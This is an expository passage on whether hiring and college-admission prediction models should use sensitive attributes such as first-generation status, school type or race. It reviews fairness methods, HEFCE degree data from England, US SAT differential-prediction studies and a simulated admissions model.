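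Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues tested their method on 47 public datasets. It improved performance on many and reduced it on far fewer. They had no sensitive attributes, so they used the first yes-or-no variable in each dataset as a substitute. Social groups may differ from one another more, or less, than groups defined this way. Ustun and colleagues point out that some groups in these experiments still lost accuracy, even with transfer learning.

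### Training with the attribute, predicting without it

All the aware models so far can give different predictions to two applicants with the same grade. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose a method that avoids this, and illustrate it with data from an American programme that profiles unemployed workers. The modeller fits a model with the sensitive attribute included, then replaces each person's value for it with the population average when making predictions. This is meant to stop the other covariates from acting as proxies for it without dropping them.

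Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, give an invented example with 50 black and 50 white defendants. Eight in ten black defendants and three in ten white ones have a criminal record. In a model that leaves out race, a record adds 70.7 percentage points to the predicted risk of failing to appear in court. In a model that includes race, a record adds 54.1 points and being black adds 33.0. The extra 16.6 points in the first model come from the effect of race, because black defendants in the example are more likely to have a record.

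Averaging out keeps the 54.1 points for a record and gives every defendant half of the 33.0 points for race, because half of the defendants are black. The average predicted risk is then 64 percent for black defendants and 37 percent for white ones, compared with 67 and 32 percent in the blind model. The true rates in this example are 80 and 20 percent, which the aware model matches on average, so averaging out understates the risk of black defendants as a group and overstates that of white defendants. Yang and Dobbie accept this because they want scores that exclude both the direct effect of race and its proxy effects.

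In the grade example, the aware model is 0.6 × grade + 0.18 × indicator. Three in ten applicants are first-generation, so averaging out the indicator adds 0.054 to everyone's prediction. Applicants with the same grade then get the same prediction, so the employer ranks applicants by grade and hires the same 47 first-generation applicants as with the blind model. First-generation applicants' predictions are still 0.126 too low, because undoing a grade penalty requires giving different predictions to people with the same grade, and averaging out prevents this.

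The method changes the ranking only if the file contains other covariates, and the change can work against first-generation applicants. Suppose 60 percent of first-generation applicants and 20 percent of others come from certain postcodes, and postcode itself has no bearing on performance. A blind model that uses postcodes adds about 0.07 to the prediction for anyone from those areas, because many people there faced the grade penalty. Averaging out removes this increase, which had partly corrected for the penalty. But it also stops the model from favouring first-generation applicants from those postcodes over equally able ones from elsewhere.

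Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi (2018), in *Eliminating Latent Discrimination*, give this second effect priority. They train a model with the sensitive attribute, then set the attribute to the same value for everyone and adjust the cut-off. If the model has no interactions, this ranks people exactly as averaging does. They treat the aware model's ranking within a group as the best evidence of who is more qualified, and they count it as discrimination if a blind model reverses that ranking to make up for the missing attribute. They acknowledge that methods that prevent proxying, including their own, lose calibration.

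### When separate models pay off

*The Impact of Split Classifiers on Group Fairness*, by Wang, Hsu and colleagues, examines how much a group could gain from its own model if data were unlimited. It compares the best blind model with the best separate models, judging each option by its error for the group it serves worse, and shows that separate models never do worse on this measure.

The gain is zero if people with the same covariates have the same chances in both groups, since one formula is then right for everyone. It is also zero if the groups' covariates do not overlap at all. For example, if first-generation graduates all came from colleges that nobody else attended, a flexible blind model could use the college to apply the right formula to each person.

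The gain from including the attribute is largest when the two groups have similar covariates, but people with the same covariates have different chances of doing well depending on their group. If the covariates are distributed identically in both groups, the gain in average absolute error is half the average gap between the groups' true chances. Suppose that at every grade, 60 percent of first-generation employees and 50 percent of the others do well. The best model without the attribute predicts 55 percent for everyone and is 5 points off for each group. The hiring example is close to this case because the two groups' grades overlap almost completely.

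These results hold when the model can take any form. An employer fitting a linear formula to a few hundred records is more restricted, so a group may be worse off under a model that uses its members' sensitive attributes.

### Groups that lose, and groups that are too small

Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, looked for such losses in medical prediction. In one example, they screened 1,152 patients for sleep apnoea, a disorder that interrupts breathing during sleep. They fitted one model without sex and age group and another with indicators for both. The table shows how often each model was wrong.

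| Group | Patients | Error without sex and age | Error with sex and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| All | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% |

The overall error fell by a point, but it rose for young men and older women. The increases amount to about one more error among the men and three among the women, which could easily be chance, although Suriyakumar and colleagues report that the effect also appears in patients not used to fit the model.

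Their invented example of 101 patients shows how indicators can do this systematically. All the young men and older women have a disease, and all the young women and older men are healthy. A model without sex and age predicts that nobody is ill and is wrong about 50 people. With an indicator for each attribute, the best model gives points for being young and points for being female. It correctly identifies the young men and older women as ill, but it also classifies all 24 young women as ill, whom the simpler model had classified correctly. Indicators for first-generation status and sex could fail first-generation women in the same way, unless the model also had a separate term for the combination.

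In four of six clinical datasets, logistic regression with simple group indicators significantly worsened the error rate for at least one group. More elaborate models did not reliably solve the problem. In one dataset, adding indicators for each combination of sex and age removed the harm to older men but harmed older women. In an intensive-care dataset, using a separate model for each group raised the error for HIV-positive patients over 30 by 10 percent.

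Part of the reason is that groups become small, because each added attribute multiplies the number of combinations and divides the records among them. Ustun and colleagues and Suriyakumar and colleagues both derive guarantees in which the number of people needed per group grows with the inverse square of the gain, so guaranteeing a gain of 5 points takes about four times as many people as guaranteeing a gain of 10.

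Ustun and colleagues therefore use the data to choose which groups to split. Their procedure starts with one model for everyone, splits by one attribute at a time, and discards any set of models that significantly harms a group in held-back data. On a sleep apnoea dataset with six groups, it produced two models, and accuracy for the group that gained most was 30.8 points higher than under the blind model. With six separate logistic regressions, the largest gain was 13.7 points. Part of the difference arises because their procedure directly minimises the number of mistakes and logistic regression does not.

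Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025), in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, train a neural network that sorts people into groups by their covariates instead of using declared groups, and a separate model for each group. The training rewards a split in which every group does better with its own model than with the common model or another group's. In their experiments, this outperformed methods that had access to the sensitive attributes. It could help an employer that is not allowed to ask about family background, if the rest of the file shows who worked long hours or attended a poorly funded school. But if the file contains only grades, the method cannot correct a grade penalty, because it puts two people with the same grades in the same group. It also aims to leave none of the groups it finds worse off, but first-generation graduates may not be one of them.

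All these methods count a more accurate prediction as a gain for the group. Suriyakumar and colleagues state this assumption and note that it fails when people want a particular result more than an accurate prediction. It usually holds for patients, but job applicants want to be hired. In the example with noisier grades, the model with the interaction is the most accurate for first-generation applicants but selects the fewest of them.

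### Testing the model group by group

An employer can check for losses in accuracy by fitting one additional model. It sets aside some of its records, perhaps a quarter, and fits a blind model and an aware model to the rest. Both models then predict whether each person in the set-aside records does well in the job.

For each group, the employer can use McNemar's test, as Ustun and colleagues do. The test compares the number of people for whom only the aware model is right with the number for whom only the blind model is right. It leaves out everyone else, because the models do equally well on them. Suppose the aware model corrects nine mistakes about first-generation employees and makes three new ones. If the two models were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the aware model would occur about 7 percent of the time. With twelve corrections and three new mistakes, the probability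 is under 2 percent.

The employer should also swap the labels, predicting first-generation employees' performance as if their parents had degrees, and the reverse. If a group's predictions improve, the model is adjusting for that group in the wrong way. Two groups require four tests and six groups require thirty-six, so each test needs stronger evidence as the number of groups grows. With four tests and an overall error rate of 10 percent, each test needs a p-value below 2.5 percent. A split of twelve to three would meet that threshold, but nine to three would not.

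When the test result is unclear, the default determines which model to use. Ustun and colleagues keep the group-specific models unless there is evidence of harm, but the test will seldom detect harm in a small group. They mention the opposite rule, using the attribute only if there is evidence of a gain, as an alternative. Suriyakumar and colleagues recommend that rule for race in clinical models. Where a group is left worse off, they suggest giving it the blind model's predictions.

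In hiring, the comparison is worth repeating for people near the cut-off, because a model can improve on average but get worse there, as happened with the indicator when grades were noisier. The employer should also compare each group's average prediction with its average result, which would show whether predictions for a group are too high or too low overall, as the PCRA's were for women. None of these checks can detect bias in the ratings, because they all use the ratings as the measure of truth.

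## Do the same grades mean the same for students from different backgrounds?

The hiring example assumes that first-generation graduates tend to be more able than others with the same grades. Few employers have data that could test this, but universities can test a similar assumption about school grades, because they have their students' school grades and university results. If students from less privileged backgrounds do better at university than others with the same school grades, a single equation for all students underpredicts their results, as the hiring example assumes. If they do worse, the equation overpredicts their results, and a model that includes their background will lower their predictions. Data from England and the United States contain both patterns.

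### Schools and neighbourhoods in England

English pupils take national exams called GCSEs at 16, and those heading for university usually take three A-levels at 18. Universities make offers mainly on A-level grades. Exam boards rather than teachers mark most of the work, so an A should represent much the same performance at any school.

The Higher Education Funding Council for England (HEFCE), which used to distribute public money to universities, checked whether the same A-level grades predict the same degree result for students from different backgrounds. Its report *Differences in degree outcomes* (2014) followed about 132,000 students aged 18 or 19 who began full-time degrees in 2007-08 with at least three A-levels. By July 2011, 63 percent had gained a first or upper second, the top two classes of degree. Students who had dropped out or were still studying counted as not having gained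 one, so the measure mixes finishing on time with doing well.

About 15 percent of these students came from independent schools, which charge fees. Their A-level grades averaged ABB, against BBC for everyone else. But state-school students got better degrees than independent-school students with the same prior grades. Among those with the equivalent of eight B grades at GCSE, 52 percent of state-school students gained a first or upper second, against 43 percent of independent-school students. At eight A grades, the figures were 73 and 69 percent.

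The gap remained after HEFCE's analysts adjusted for subject, sex, ethnicity, home area and university. A man with BBB from a state school had the same chance of a first or upper second as a similar man with ABB from an independent school, a difference of one A-level grade. The difference was about a third of a grade among students with three As and about one and a half grades among those with CCC. After these adjustments, state-school students were ahead at every university in the data, by around five percentage points at the most selective.

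The result is the opposite for neighbourhoods. HEFCE sorted students' home areas by the share of children living in low-income households. Among students with ABB, 77 percent of those from the most advantaged fifth of areas gained a first or upper second, compared with 67 percent of those from the most deprived fifth. Part of this gap reflects other differences between the students. HEFCE's published coefficients imply that a student from the most deprived areas with a 67 percent chance of such a degree would have about a 72 percent chance if they came from the most advantaged areas and were otherwise the same.

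### Why the two markers disagree

A-levels underpredict the later results of state-school students but overpredict those of students from poor neighbourhoods, although both backgrounds usually count as signs of disadvantage. HEFCE did not try to identify the causes, but part of the reason must be that the two markers identify very different groups. State schools taught 85 percent of these students, most of whom were not poor. Comparing school types therefore separates out a privileged minority whose A-levels overpredict their later results, while the deprivation index picks out students from deprived areas.

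The formula from the hiring example suggests a further reason. A grade penalty raises a group's correct prediction, and anything that later holds down the group's results lowers it. Small classes and practised exam preparation raise A-level grades, but that help stops when a pupil leaves school. Independent-school pupils may therefore have a grade advantage that does not last, which amounts to a penalty for everyone else. Poverty can continue after school. A student from a poor area may also have a grade penalty, but if she has to work long hours to pay her rent, her degree result suffers too, and the data show only the net effect.

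This account fits the figures, though one small group complicates it. About 3 percent of the students had moved from independent to state schools between their GCSEs and their A-levels. Among students with BCC at A-level, 53 percent of those who had moved gained a first or upper second, against 58 percent of those who had always been in state schools. A-level exam preparation can't explain that difference, so earlier schooling or family background probably plays a part.

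The two effects can apply to the same person. At BBB, the neighbourhood effect in HEFCE's model is half to two thirds the size of the school effect. A state-school student from one of the poorest areas would therefore still have a slightly better chance than an otherwise similar independent-school student from one of the richest.

HEFCE's data did not include parents' education, so these findings are not directly about first-generation students. They do show that knowing a student is "disadvantaged" is not enough to tell whether a prediction should be raised or lowered.

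### Standing out at school

HEFCE's findings about schools' average results appear to contradict each other. It found that a student with BBB from a school where the average grade is C tends to do better at university than one with BBB from a school where the average is A. But it also concluded that a school's average performance does not affect degree results. For example, 79 percent of students with AAB gained a first or upper second, whether their school was in the top or bottom fifth.

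The details remove most of the contradiction. HEFCE found no clear difference in degree results among the weakest four fifths of schools, but students from the strongest fifth did worse than others with the same A-levels, except at the highest grades. The AAB example is close to that exception. A student who gets BBB and is below the school's average must attend a very strong school, so comparing students with their school's average largely separates the strongest schools from the rest. A third of the students from the strongest fifth had been to independent schools, compared with 1 percent from the weakest fifth, which explains some of the difference, but a smaller gap remained among state schools alone.

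The regression makes the connection even harder to see. It includes the school's average, the student's rank within the school, and whether the student was above or below the average. HEFCE's analysts estimated the effect of the average by changing it while holding the student's rank fixed. But a student with BBB who moved from a very strong school to a weak one would rise in the ranking, and rank matters a good deal. By the model's coefficients, if a student in the top fifth of the school has a 70 percent chance of a first or upper second, an otherwise identical student in the bottom fifth has about a 58 percent chance. Because rank was already in the model, the school's average explained little more, and coming from a weaker school slightly improved men's chances and slightly reduced women's.

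An admissions office therefore learns more from how far an applicant stood out from classmates than from the school's position in a league table. The evidence here gives little support for marking down everyone from a below-average school.

### The figures HEFCE got the wrong way round

HEFCE's separate report on 2013-14 graduates, *Differences in degree outcomes* (2015), found that 82 percent of independent-school graduates and 73 percent of state-school graduates got a first or upper second. The original version had the two figures the wrong way round, and several newspapers ran headlines about state pupils' success before Alan Smithers, who studies education at the University of Buckingham, and his colleagues queried the table. HEFCE corrected the report, but the wrong figures are still easy to find.

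Neither figure is much evidence of what a grade means, because neither accounts for the grades students entered with. Independent-school pupils do better overall because far more of them arrive with top A-levels. After adjusting for entry qualifications and other factors, HEFCE still found state-school graduates four percentage points ahead, and the correction did not change that estimate.

In *HEFCE's Blunder*, Smithers argues that the state-school advantage is too small to justify a general rule. Among graduates who had entered with grades between CCC and AAB, 83 percent of those from state schools and 80 percent of those from independent schools gained a first or upper second. But he pooled nine combinations of grades, and independent-school graduates were concentrated in the higher ones, where everyone does better. Within each combination, the state-school lead was between four and eight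 points. Weighted by the number of state-school graduates with each set of grades, the lead averages about six points, twice the three-point gap in his pooled figures.

Smithers is right that the lead vanishes among students with three As, 93 percent of whom gained a first or upper second whichever kind of school they had attended. That may be partly because nearly all of these students succeed, leaving little room for a difference. When HEFCE's analysts counted only firsts in the 2014 study, they found stronger effects of school type.

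Researchers at Cambridge Assessment, the university's exams arm, reached a similar conclusion about people who graduated a year earlier. Among students with similar A-levels at the Russell Group of research-intensive universities, those from independent schools were about a third less likely to get a first or upper second than those from state schools, according to Times Higher Education's *Cambridge study details state school students' 'advantage' over private school peers* (2015). Independent schools' head teachers objected that the study excluded many of their strongest pupils by leaving out four-year courses and some alternative qualifications.

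### Contextual admissions

Many English universities already judge an applicant's grades in the context of their school, neighbourhood or family circumstances, and some make lower offers to applicants who qualify. *Contextual admissions* (2026), a guide from Universities UK, the body that represents universities, states the aim as admitting students "based on their potential to succeed" rather than on barriers they could not control. Who qualifies varies considerably between English universities.

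HEFCE's results support this reasoning better for some markers than for others. A lower offer to a state-school applicant corrects an underprediction, at least when the rival applicant comes from an independent school. Students from deprived areas, however, do worse on average than others with the same A-levels, so a lower offer to them does not correct an underprediction. A university may still want to make one to widen opportunity or share the benefits of a degree more fairly, but that is a decision about whom to admit rather than a better prediction, and the university should expect to provide extra support.

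The results of contextual offers have been reassuring so far. Boliver (2025) studied 11,392 people who entered Durham University from 2018 to 2020, around a fifth of them through contextual admission. Times Higher Education's *Contextual offers 'don't set students up to fail', study shows* reports that a gap in degree results remained, but that there was little evidence the offers had set students up to fail. The Sutton Trust's *Evidence review on university contextual admissions* (2026) describes a similar pattern in other studies: high success rates, some remaining gaps and, in a few cases, marginally lower first-year results. England has no standardised national data on these students.

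A remaining gap does not show that the offers were too low. Students with contextual offers tend to enter with lower grades, so some gap would appear even if the same grades predicted better performance for them than for other students. A more useful test would compare students who barely met the contextual offer with those who barely met the standard one. If the first group did worse, the grade reduction would be larger than prediction alone can justify.

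### Parents' education in the United States

American researchers have data on parents' education, which comes closer to the first-generation example. Marini, Westrick and colleagues (2019), in *Differential Validity and Prediction of the SAT*, examined 223,858 students who entered 171 four-year colleges in 2017. They worked for the College Board, which owns the SAT admissions test and so has an interest in the result. At each college they fitted one equation to all students, predicting first-year grade averages from school grades, SAT scores or both. They then subtracted each student's predicted average from the actual one.

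The table shows the mean difference for each level of parental education, in points on a scale from 0 to about 4. A minus sign means the equation overpredicted.

| Highest education of either parent | Students | School grades only | SAT only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No high school diploma | 12,850 | −0.15 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| High school diploma | 48,127 | −0.12 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| Associate (two-year) degree | 15,659 | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
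| Bachelor's degree | 80,465 | +0.05 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Graduate degree | 63,539 | +0.09 | +0.03 | +0.04 |

The prediction error changes sign at the bachelor's degree, where colleges usually draw the line for first-generation status. As a group, students whose parents had no bachelor's degree earned first-year grades about 0.12 points lower than their school grades predicted, and about 0.07 lower when the equation also used the SAT. Marini and colleagues call these differences minor, and they are small beside the standard deviation of first-year grades, 0.81, but they run in the opposite direction from the hiring example.

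Unlike A-levels, American school grades come from teachers, whose standards vary between schools, so an A from a school with weaker students may reflect less preparation. The SAT puts everyone on one scale. This difference would explain why the equation overpredicted most when it used school grades alone, and why adding the SAT helped most for students whose parents had not finished high school. It may also partly explain why the findings for English exams differ from those for American school grades.

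School grades and test scores together also correlated less strongly with first-year grades for students with less educated parents. The correlation was 0.54 for students whose parents had no high school diploma and 0.63 for those with a parent who had a graduate degree. This resembles the earlier example in which first-generation grades were noisier, but it is only suggestive, because a group whose members are more alike can show a lower correlation even when the same equation fits everybody.

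### First-generation students at highly selective colleges

Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues (2025), in *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges*, studied 14,620 students who started between 2017 and 2023 at several of the twelve most prestigious private universities in the United States. SAT scores predicted first-year grades there far better than high school grades did. A perfect SAT score, compared with 1200, was associated with a first-year average 0.43 points higher, while a high school average of 4.0, compared with 3.2, was associated with a first-year average less than 0.1 points higher.

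They found no sign that the tests underpredicted grades for students from less advantaged backgrounds, and they describe this as an absence of bias. But the tests slightly overpredicted for first-generation students. At a score of 1400, first-generation students' first-year averages were 0.07 below those of other students with similar school grades, family income and high schools. The gap was 0.04 at 1300 and 0.10 at 1500, because an extra 100 points on the SAT went with a gain of 0.08 for first-generation students and 0.11 for the rest. The line for first-generation students is flatter, as in the example with noisier grades.

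In *How Test Optional Policies in College Admissions Disproportionately Harm High Achieving Applicants*, Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine (2025) found that test scores at one elite college predicted first-year grades equally well across income and other demographic groups. They also found that high-achieving first-generation applicants who reported their scores were 2.4 times as likely to get in as those who withheld them, because elite colleges consider a score in light of the applicant's background. These colleges evidently give first-generation applicants extra credit for a high score, although the score does not predict better grades for them than for anyone else.

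### Different colleges, different gaps

National averages hide a lot of variation between colleges. Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce, in *Differential Prediction Generalization in College Admissions Testing*, used College Board data on students who entered 176 colleges from 2006 to 2008. They compared ethnic groups and sexes rather than levels of parental education. On average, Black students' first-year grades were 0.19 lower than those of white students with the same school grades and SAT scores, and Hispanic students' were 0.10 lower. But at one college the prediction equations for Black and white students were almost identical, and at many others the prediction for one group or another was too high or too low by as much as 0.25.

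Chance would produce some of this spread in samples of different sizes. But substantial variation remained after Aguinis and colleagues allowed for chance, the narrow range of scores among admitted students, and differences in the mix of students. A correction estimated from national data could therefore be the wrong size at a particular college, or even be in the wrong direction.

A student's background can also stand in for the school they attended. Mbekeani and Koretz (2024), in *Differential Prediction for Disadvantaged Students and Schools*, studied people who finished New York City's public high schools in 2011 and enrolled at the City University of New York. After accounting for school characteristics, they found no over- or underprediction by race among students from the same high school. Overprediction was instead associated with the proportion of Black and Hispanic students at the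 school, whatever the student's own race. A model that included race but no information about schools would have lowered predictions for Black students from schools whose graduates did as well as expected.

In England, students from the strongest and most expensive schools did worse than their grades predicted, while in New York this was true of students from schools with many Black and Hispanic students. Information about schools is useful in both places, but a correction based on one country's results would not work in the other.

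### Are university grades a fair yardstick?

All of these studies treat university results as accurate, but disadvantage may affect them too. Friedman and colleagues note that their test detects a biased exam only if colleges then judge students "in a system without such bias". If lecturers mark some students down, university grades have the same flaw as managers' ratings in the hiring example, and an aware model will reproduce it.

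Even if marking is fair, students may study under unequal conditions. Those with less educated parents may do more paid work, know less about how universities operate, or have been less well prepared at school. Marini and colleagues list such possibilities, along with differences in the courses students choose, and note that nobody has isolated the main cause. If these conditions lower grades, a prediction of lower grades would be accurate, but it would partly reflect conditions that the university could improve. A university that used the prediction to reject applicants would be penalising them partly for its own shortcomings.

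HEFCE's 2015 report gives this objection some support. Graduates from neighbourhoods where few young people go to university were 11 percentage points less likely to get a first or upper second than those from neighbourhoods where many do, and entry grades and other measured factors accounted for all but three points of that gap. For Black and minority ethnic graduates the gap was 16 points, and the same factors accounted for only one point. Something the entry records do not capture, before or during university, must explain most of that gap.

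The distortion can also favour the disadvantaged group. The Cambridge Assessment researchers suggested that independent-school students from well-off families may have less incentive to work hard at university. If so, their lower results understate what they could do, and the state-school advantage partly reflects effort.

This objection applies differently to employers, because they use university grades to predict job performance. Suppose that first-generation students do worse at university than their school grades suggested, solely because they have less time to study. An admissions model then overpredicts their university performance. A hiring model that relies on their university grades underpredicts their job performance if the obstacles end at graduation. Overprediction at admission is therefore compatible with the grade penalty in the hiring example, and could even be its source.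 If the obstacles continue into the first job, the penalty may disappear. Only data on job performance can show whether they do.

### Students the data leave out

Selective observation affects this evidence too, because nobody knows what grades rejected applicants would have earned. Suppose a college's first-generation applicants and its other applicants all have the same SAT score, and in each group half would average 3.6 at college and half 3.4. The college can tell the stronger applicants from the weaker ones using essays and references that researchers never see. If it admits both kinds of first-generation applicant but only the stronger kind of other applicant, the first-generation students it admits will average 3.5 and the others 3.6. Researchers would conclude that the test overpredicts first-generation students' grades by a tenth of a grade point compared with other students' grades,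 although the two groups of applicants would have earned the same grades.

That artificial gap is larger than the 0.07 that Friedman and colleagues found at a score of 1400. They acknowledge the problem in a footnote and argue that it would not affect their comparison if the unseen qualities were related to scores in the same way in every group. Extra credit for first-generation applicants, of the kind Sacerdote and colleagues describe, would probably violate that condition. So the overprediction at elite colleges may come partly from their admissions policies.

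In England the effect could be in the opposite direction. If almost every independent-school pupil with BBB goes to university, but only the keener state-school pupils with the same grades do, the state-school students in HEFCE's data will be unusually motivated. HEFCE also left out about a fifth of young entrants because they did not have three A-levels.

Statistical corrections for the narrow range of scores do not solve this. Aguinis and colleagues explain that the usual corrections assume admitted and rejected applicants with the same recorded scores would have done equally well, which is the point in doubt. A model fitted to enrolled students is still useful for deciding which of them to offer tutoring. It is less useful for choosing among applicants, and even less so if the college changes its admissions policy.

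### What an aware model would do to each group

Adding an indicator for a group to a model makes the group's average prediction equal its average result. Including the attribute would therefore change each group's predictions, on average, by the average errors above.

Adding a sensitive attribute to a model usually changes the predictions most for the smaller group. Of the people who graduated in 2013-14 and had entered with BBB, 7,175 came from state schools and 985 from independent schools. A model that used only their grades would give all of them an 82 percent chance of a first or upper second. Adding school type would raise the figure to 83 percent for state-school students and lower it to 75 percent for independent-school students. The grades-only model underpredicts state-school students only slightly because they make up most of the data.

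| Group | What the blind model knows | Change when the model knows the group |
|---|---|---|
| State-school students, England | A-levels of BBB | Up 1 point, to 83% |
| Independent-school students, England | A-levels of BBB | Down 7 points, to 75% |
| Most deprived fifth of areas, England | A-levels of ABB | Down, to 67% |
| Most advantaged fifth of areas, England | A-levels of ABB | Up, to 77% |
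| Parents without a bachelor's degree, US | School grades | Down 0.12 grade points |
| Parents without a bachelor's degree, US | School grades and SAT | Down 0.07 grade points |
| Parents with a bachelor's degree or more, US | School grades | Up 0.07 grade points |
| Parents with a bachelor's degree or more, US | School grades and SAT | Up 0.03 grade points |

A college that chose students purely by predicted first-year grades would therefore admit fewer first-generation applicants if its model included their parents' education. Including SAT scores as well would reduce this effect but not eliminate it. At the elite colleges that Friedman and colleagues studied, a model with an interaction between SAT score and first-generation status would lower predictions most for the highest-scoring first-generation applicants, whom such colleges are most likely to want. First-generation applicants' predicted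 grades would be about 0.10 below other applicants' at a score of 1500 and 0.04 below at 1300.

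## A simulated college admission with and without race

Evidence from American colleges suggests that including parents' education in a model usually lowers its predictions for first-generation students, and that including race usually does the same for Black students. Yet in their 2018 simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues found that a college that included race in its model could admit more Black students without admitting more students who went on to earn low grades. Both findings can hold because the simulated college could set a different cut-off for each group.

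### The simulation

The data come from the National Education Longitudinal Study of 1988, in which the US Department of Education followed a nationally representative sample of pupils from eighth grade until 2000, when they were in their mid-twenties. Kleinberg and colleagues kept those who had attended a four-year college and compared 4,274 white students with 469 Black students.

The predictors describe each student's time at high school, including course grades, credits taken in each subject, hours of extracurricular activities, and scores on the survey's own tests in reading, maths, science and social studies. The public data has no SAT scores. Black students scored between 6 and 9 points lower than white students on the tenth-grade tests, on a scale with a standard deviation of 10.

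The outcome is whether a student's college grade average was below 2.75, roughly a B minus. This was true of 30.5 percent of the Black students and 17.8 percent of the white students.

Kleinberg and colleagues compared three simple regressions that predicted the chance of a low grade average. The first left out race and the second included it. The third also left out race, but used predictors adjusted so that each had the same mean for Black and white students. The simulated college admitted half of the sample. To vary the racial make-up of the class, it ranked Black and white students separately and admitted students from the top of the Black list until it reached a target.

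The table compares classes in which 14 percent of students went on to have a low average.

| Model | Black share of the admitted class |
|---|---|
| Blind | 7% |
| Blind, with equalised predictors | 11% |
| Aware | 19% |

The race-blind model put some Black students in the second-riskiest tenth when the race-aware model put them in the safest tenth. Kleinberg and colleagues attribute this to a difference between Black and white students in how high school results were related to college grades.

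### Why a preference for equity leaves the prediction alone

The theorem behind the simulation concerns two planners. Suppose each has 100 college places to fill. One wants only the class with the best expected grades. The other also wants good grades, but would accept slightly lower ones for a class with more Black students.

Suppose the second planner has decided to give 20 places to Black applicants. The make-up of the class is then fixed, so she only has to get the best grades. She should rank applicants within each group by expected grades and take the top 20 Black applicants and the top 80 others. If she took anyone else, she could swap that person for someone from the same group with higher expected grades, which would improve the class's expected grades without changing its make-up.

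By the same reasoning, she should admit from the top of each list whether she gives Black applicants 10 places, 30, or any other number. The first planner's best class also comes from the top of each list. He stops where the last person admitted from each list has the same expected grade, which amounts to one threshold for everybody. She goes further down the Black list, so her threshold is lower for Black applicants than for others.

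Both planners therefore need the same two lists, in the best possible order, so they should want the same model. Both should include race if it helps to rank applicants, and the best model will give it no weight if it doesn't. Leaving race out discards information, and Reich points out that the added uncertainty can worsen disparities.

The theorem is about the best possible prediction, but a race-aware model fitted to only a few hundred records from the smaller group could rank that group's applicants less accurately than a race-blind one.

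Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, reach the same conclusion with a planner who cares about the outcomes of the people admitted, not the make-up of the class itself, and gives more weight to good outcomes in the disadvantaged group. She admits people whose expected outcome, multiplied by their group's weight, reaches a common cut-off. The weights therefore change the admission thresholds but not the estimated chances of success. If the cut-off is 0.75 and the weights are 1 for the advantaged group and 1.25 for the disadvantaged group, she admits people with at least a 75 percent chance of success from the advantaged group and at least a 60 percent chance from the disadvantaged group.

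### How race can help when it lowers the predictions

An opinion piece in Inside Higher Ed attributes the simulation's result to differences in test preparation. A student who scores 1400 on the SAT without preparation may be more capable than one who gets the same score on the third attempt with a weekly tutor. But if this were the main reason, a single equation for all students would underpredict Black students' college grades, and most studies find that it overpredicts them.

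An example with four applicants and two places shows how including race can help. In the invented data, test scores predict college grades better than school grades do for white students, while the reverse is true for Black students. Most past students are white, so a model that ignores race relies mainly on test scores. Of the two Black applicants, Cara has the better test score and Dan has the better school grades. The predictions of the model that includes race are right on average.

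| Applicant | Blind prediction | Aware prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Anna (white) | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Ben (white) | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Cara (Black) | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Dan (Black) | 3.1 | 3.0 |

The blind model overpredicts for the two Black applicants by an average of 0.25, so including race lowers both predictions. It also reverses the two applicants' order. If the college wants one student from each group, the blind model selects Anna and Cara, whose expected grades average 3.1. The aware model selects Anna and Dan, an equally diverse class whose expected grades average 3.2.

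If the college cared only about grades, it would admit Anna and Ben, who average 3.25. Replacing Ben with a Black applicant lowers the average by 0.15 with the blind model but only 0.05 with the aware one. For the same loss in grades, a college can therefore admit more Black students if its model includes race.

The gain comes from ranking Dan above Cara, not from correcting the overprediction. If the college only subtracted 0.25 from both Black applicants' blind predictions, Cara would still rank above Dan, and a college looking for one Black student would still choose her. The order can change only if the file contains at least two covariates whose relative weights differ between groups. The flatter link between SAT scores and grades among first-generation students at elite colleges would not be enough, because the student with the higher score would still rank first.

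The example also casts doubt on the size of the gain in the simulation, though less on whether such gains are possible. If the college admitted both Cara and Dan, or neither, their order wouldn't matter. Half of the simulated sample is about 2,370 people, and 19 percent of that is about 450, which is nearly all of the 469 Black students. With so few left out, reordering the Black students could change the share of low averages in the class by less than one percentage point. Survey weights might account for this if they make Black students a larger share of the sample than they are in the raw counts. Otherwise, a better ranking of Black students can't explain most of the gap between 7 and 19 percent.

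### When everyone must face the same threshold

If the college must apply one threshold to everybody, it admits Anna and Ben under the aware model, and no Black applicants. Under the blind model, it admits Anna and Cara. A college that wants a diverse class might then reasonably choose the blind model, even though it selects Cara over Dan, who would probably do better. The theorem no longer holds, because choosing the model is now the college's only way to act on its preference for equity.

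This is a practical problem for American colleges, which may no longer use race in admissions decisions. *Algorithms Used by Universities to Predict Student Success May Be Racially Biased*, a summary by the American Educational Research Association, gives a similar warning about models that predict how students will do. If colleges used these models for admissions, they might turn away applicants because earlier students of the same race had been less successful.

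A regulator usually can't set an employer's thresholds either. Rambachan and colleagues also consider a regulator that can only ban employers from using certain characteristics. Some of the employers want to discriminate. Each additional characteristic that employers may use makes honest employers' predictions more accurate, but also gives discriminatory employers another way to screen out the disadvantaged group. If employers have to disclose their data, training procedure and decision rule, the regulator can see which characteristics predict performance. It can allow those and ban the rest, which in the model eliminates discrimination.

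That result depends on the assumption, in this part of the model, that people with the same relevant characteristics perform equally well whatever their group, so the regulator loses nothing by banning group membership as well. The assumption fails where first-generation graduates outperform others with the same grades, and a ban would then leave the underprediction in place.

### Biased records

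Rambachan and colleagues also consider records that misstate the true outcome, such as performance reviews from prejudiced managers. They argue that the planner should still use these records and include group membership. She should fit the model that best predicts the recorded outcome, use her beliefs about the bias to convert its predictions into predictions of the true outcome, and then set thresholds.

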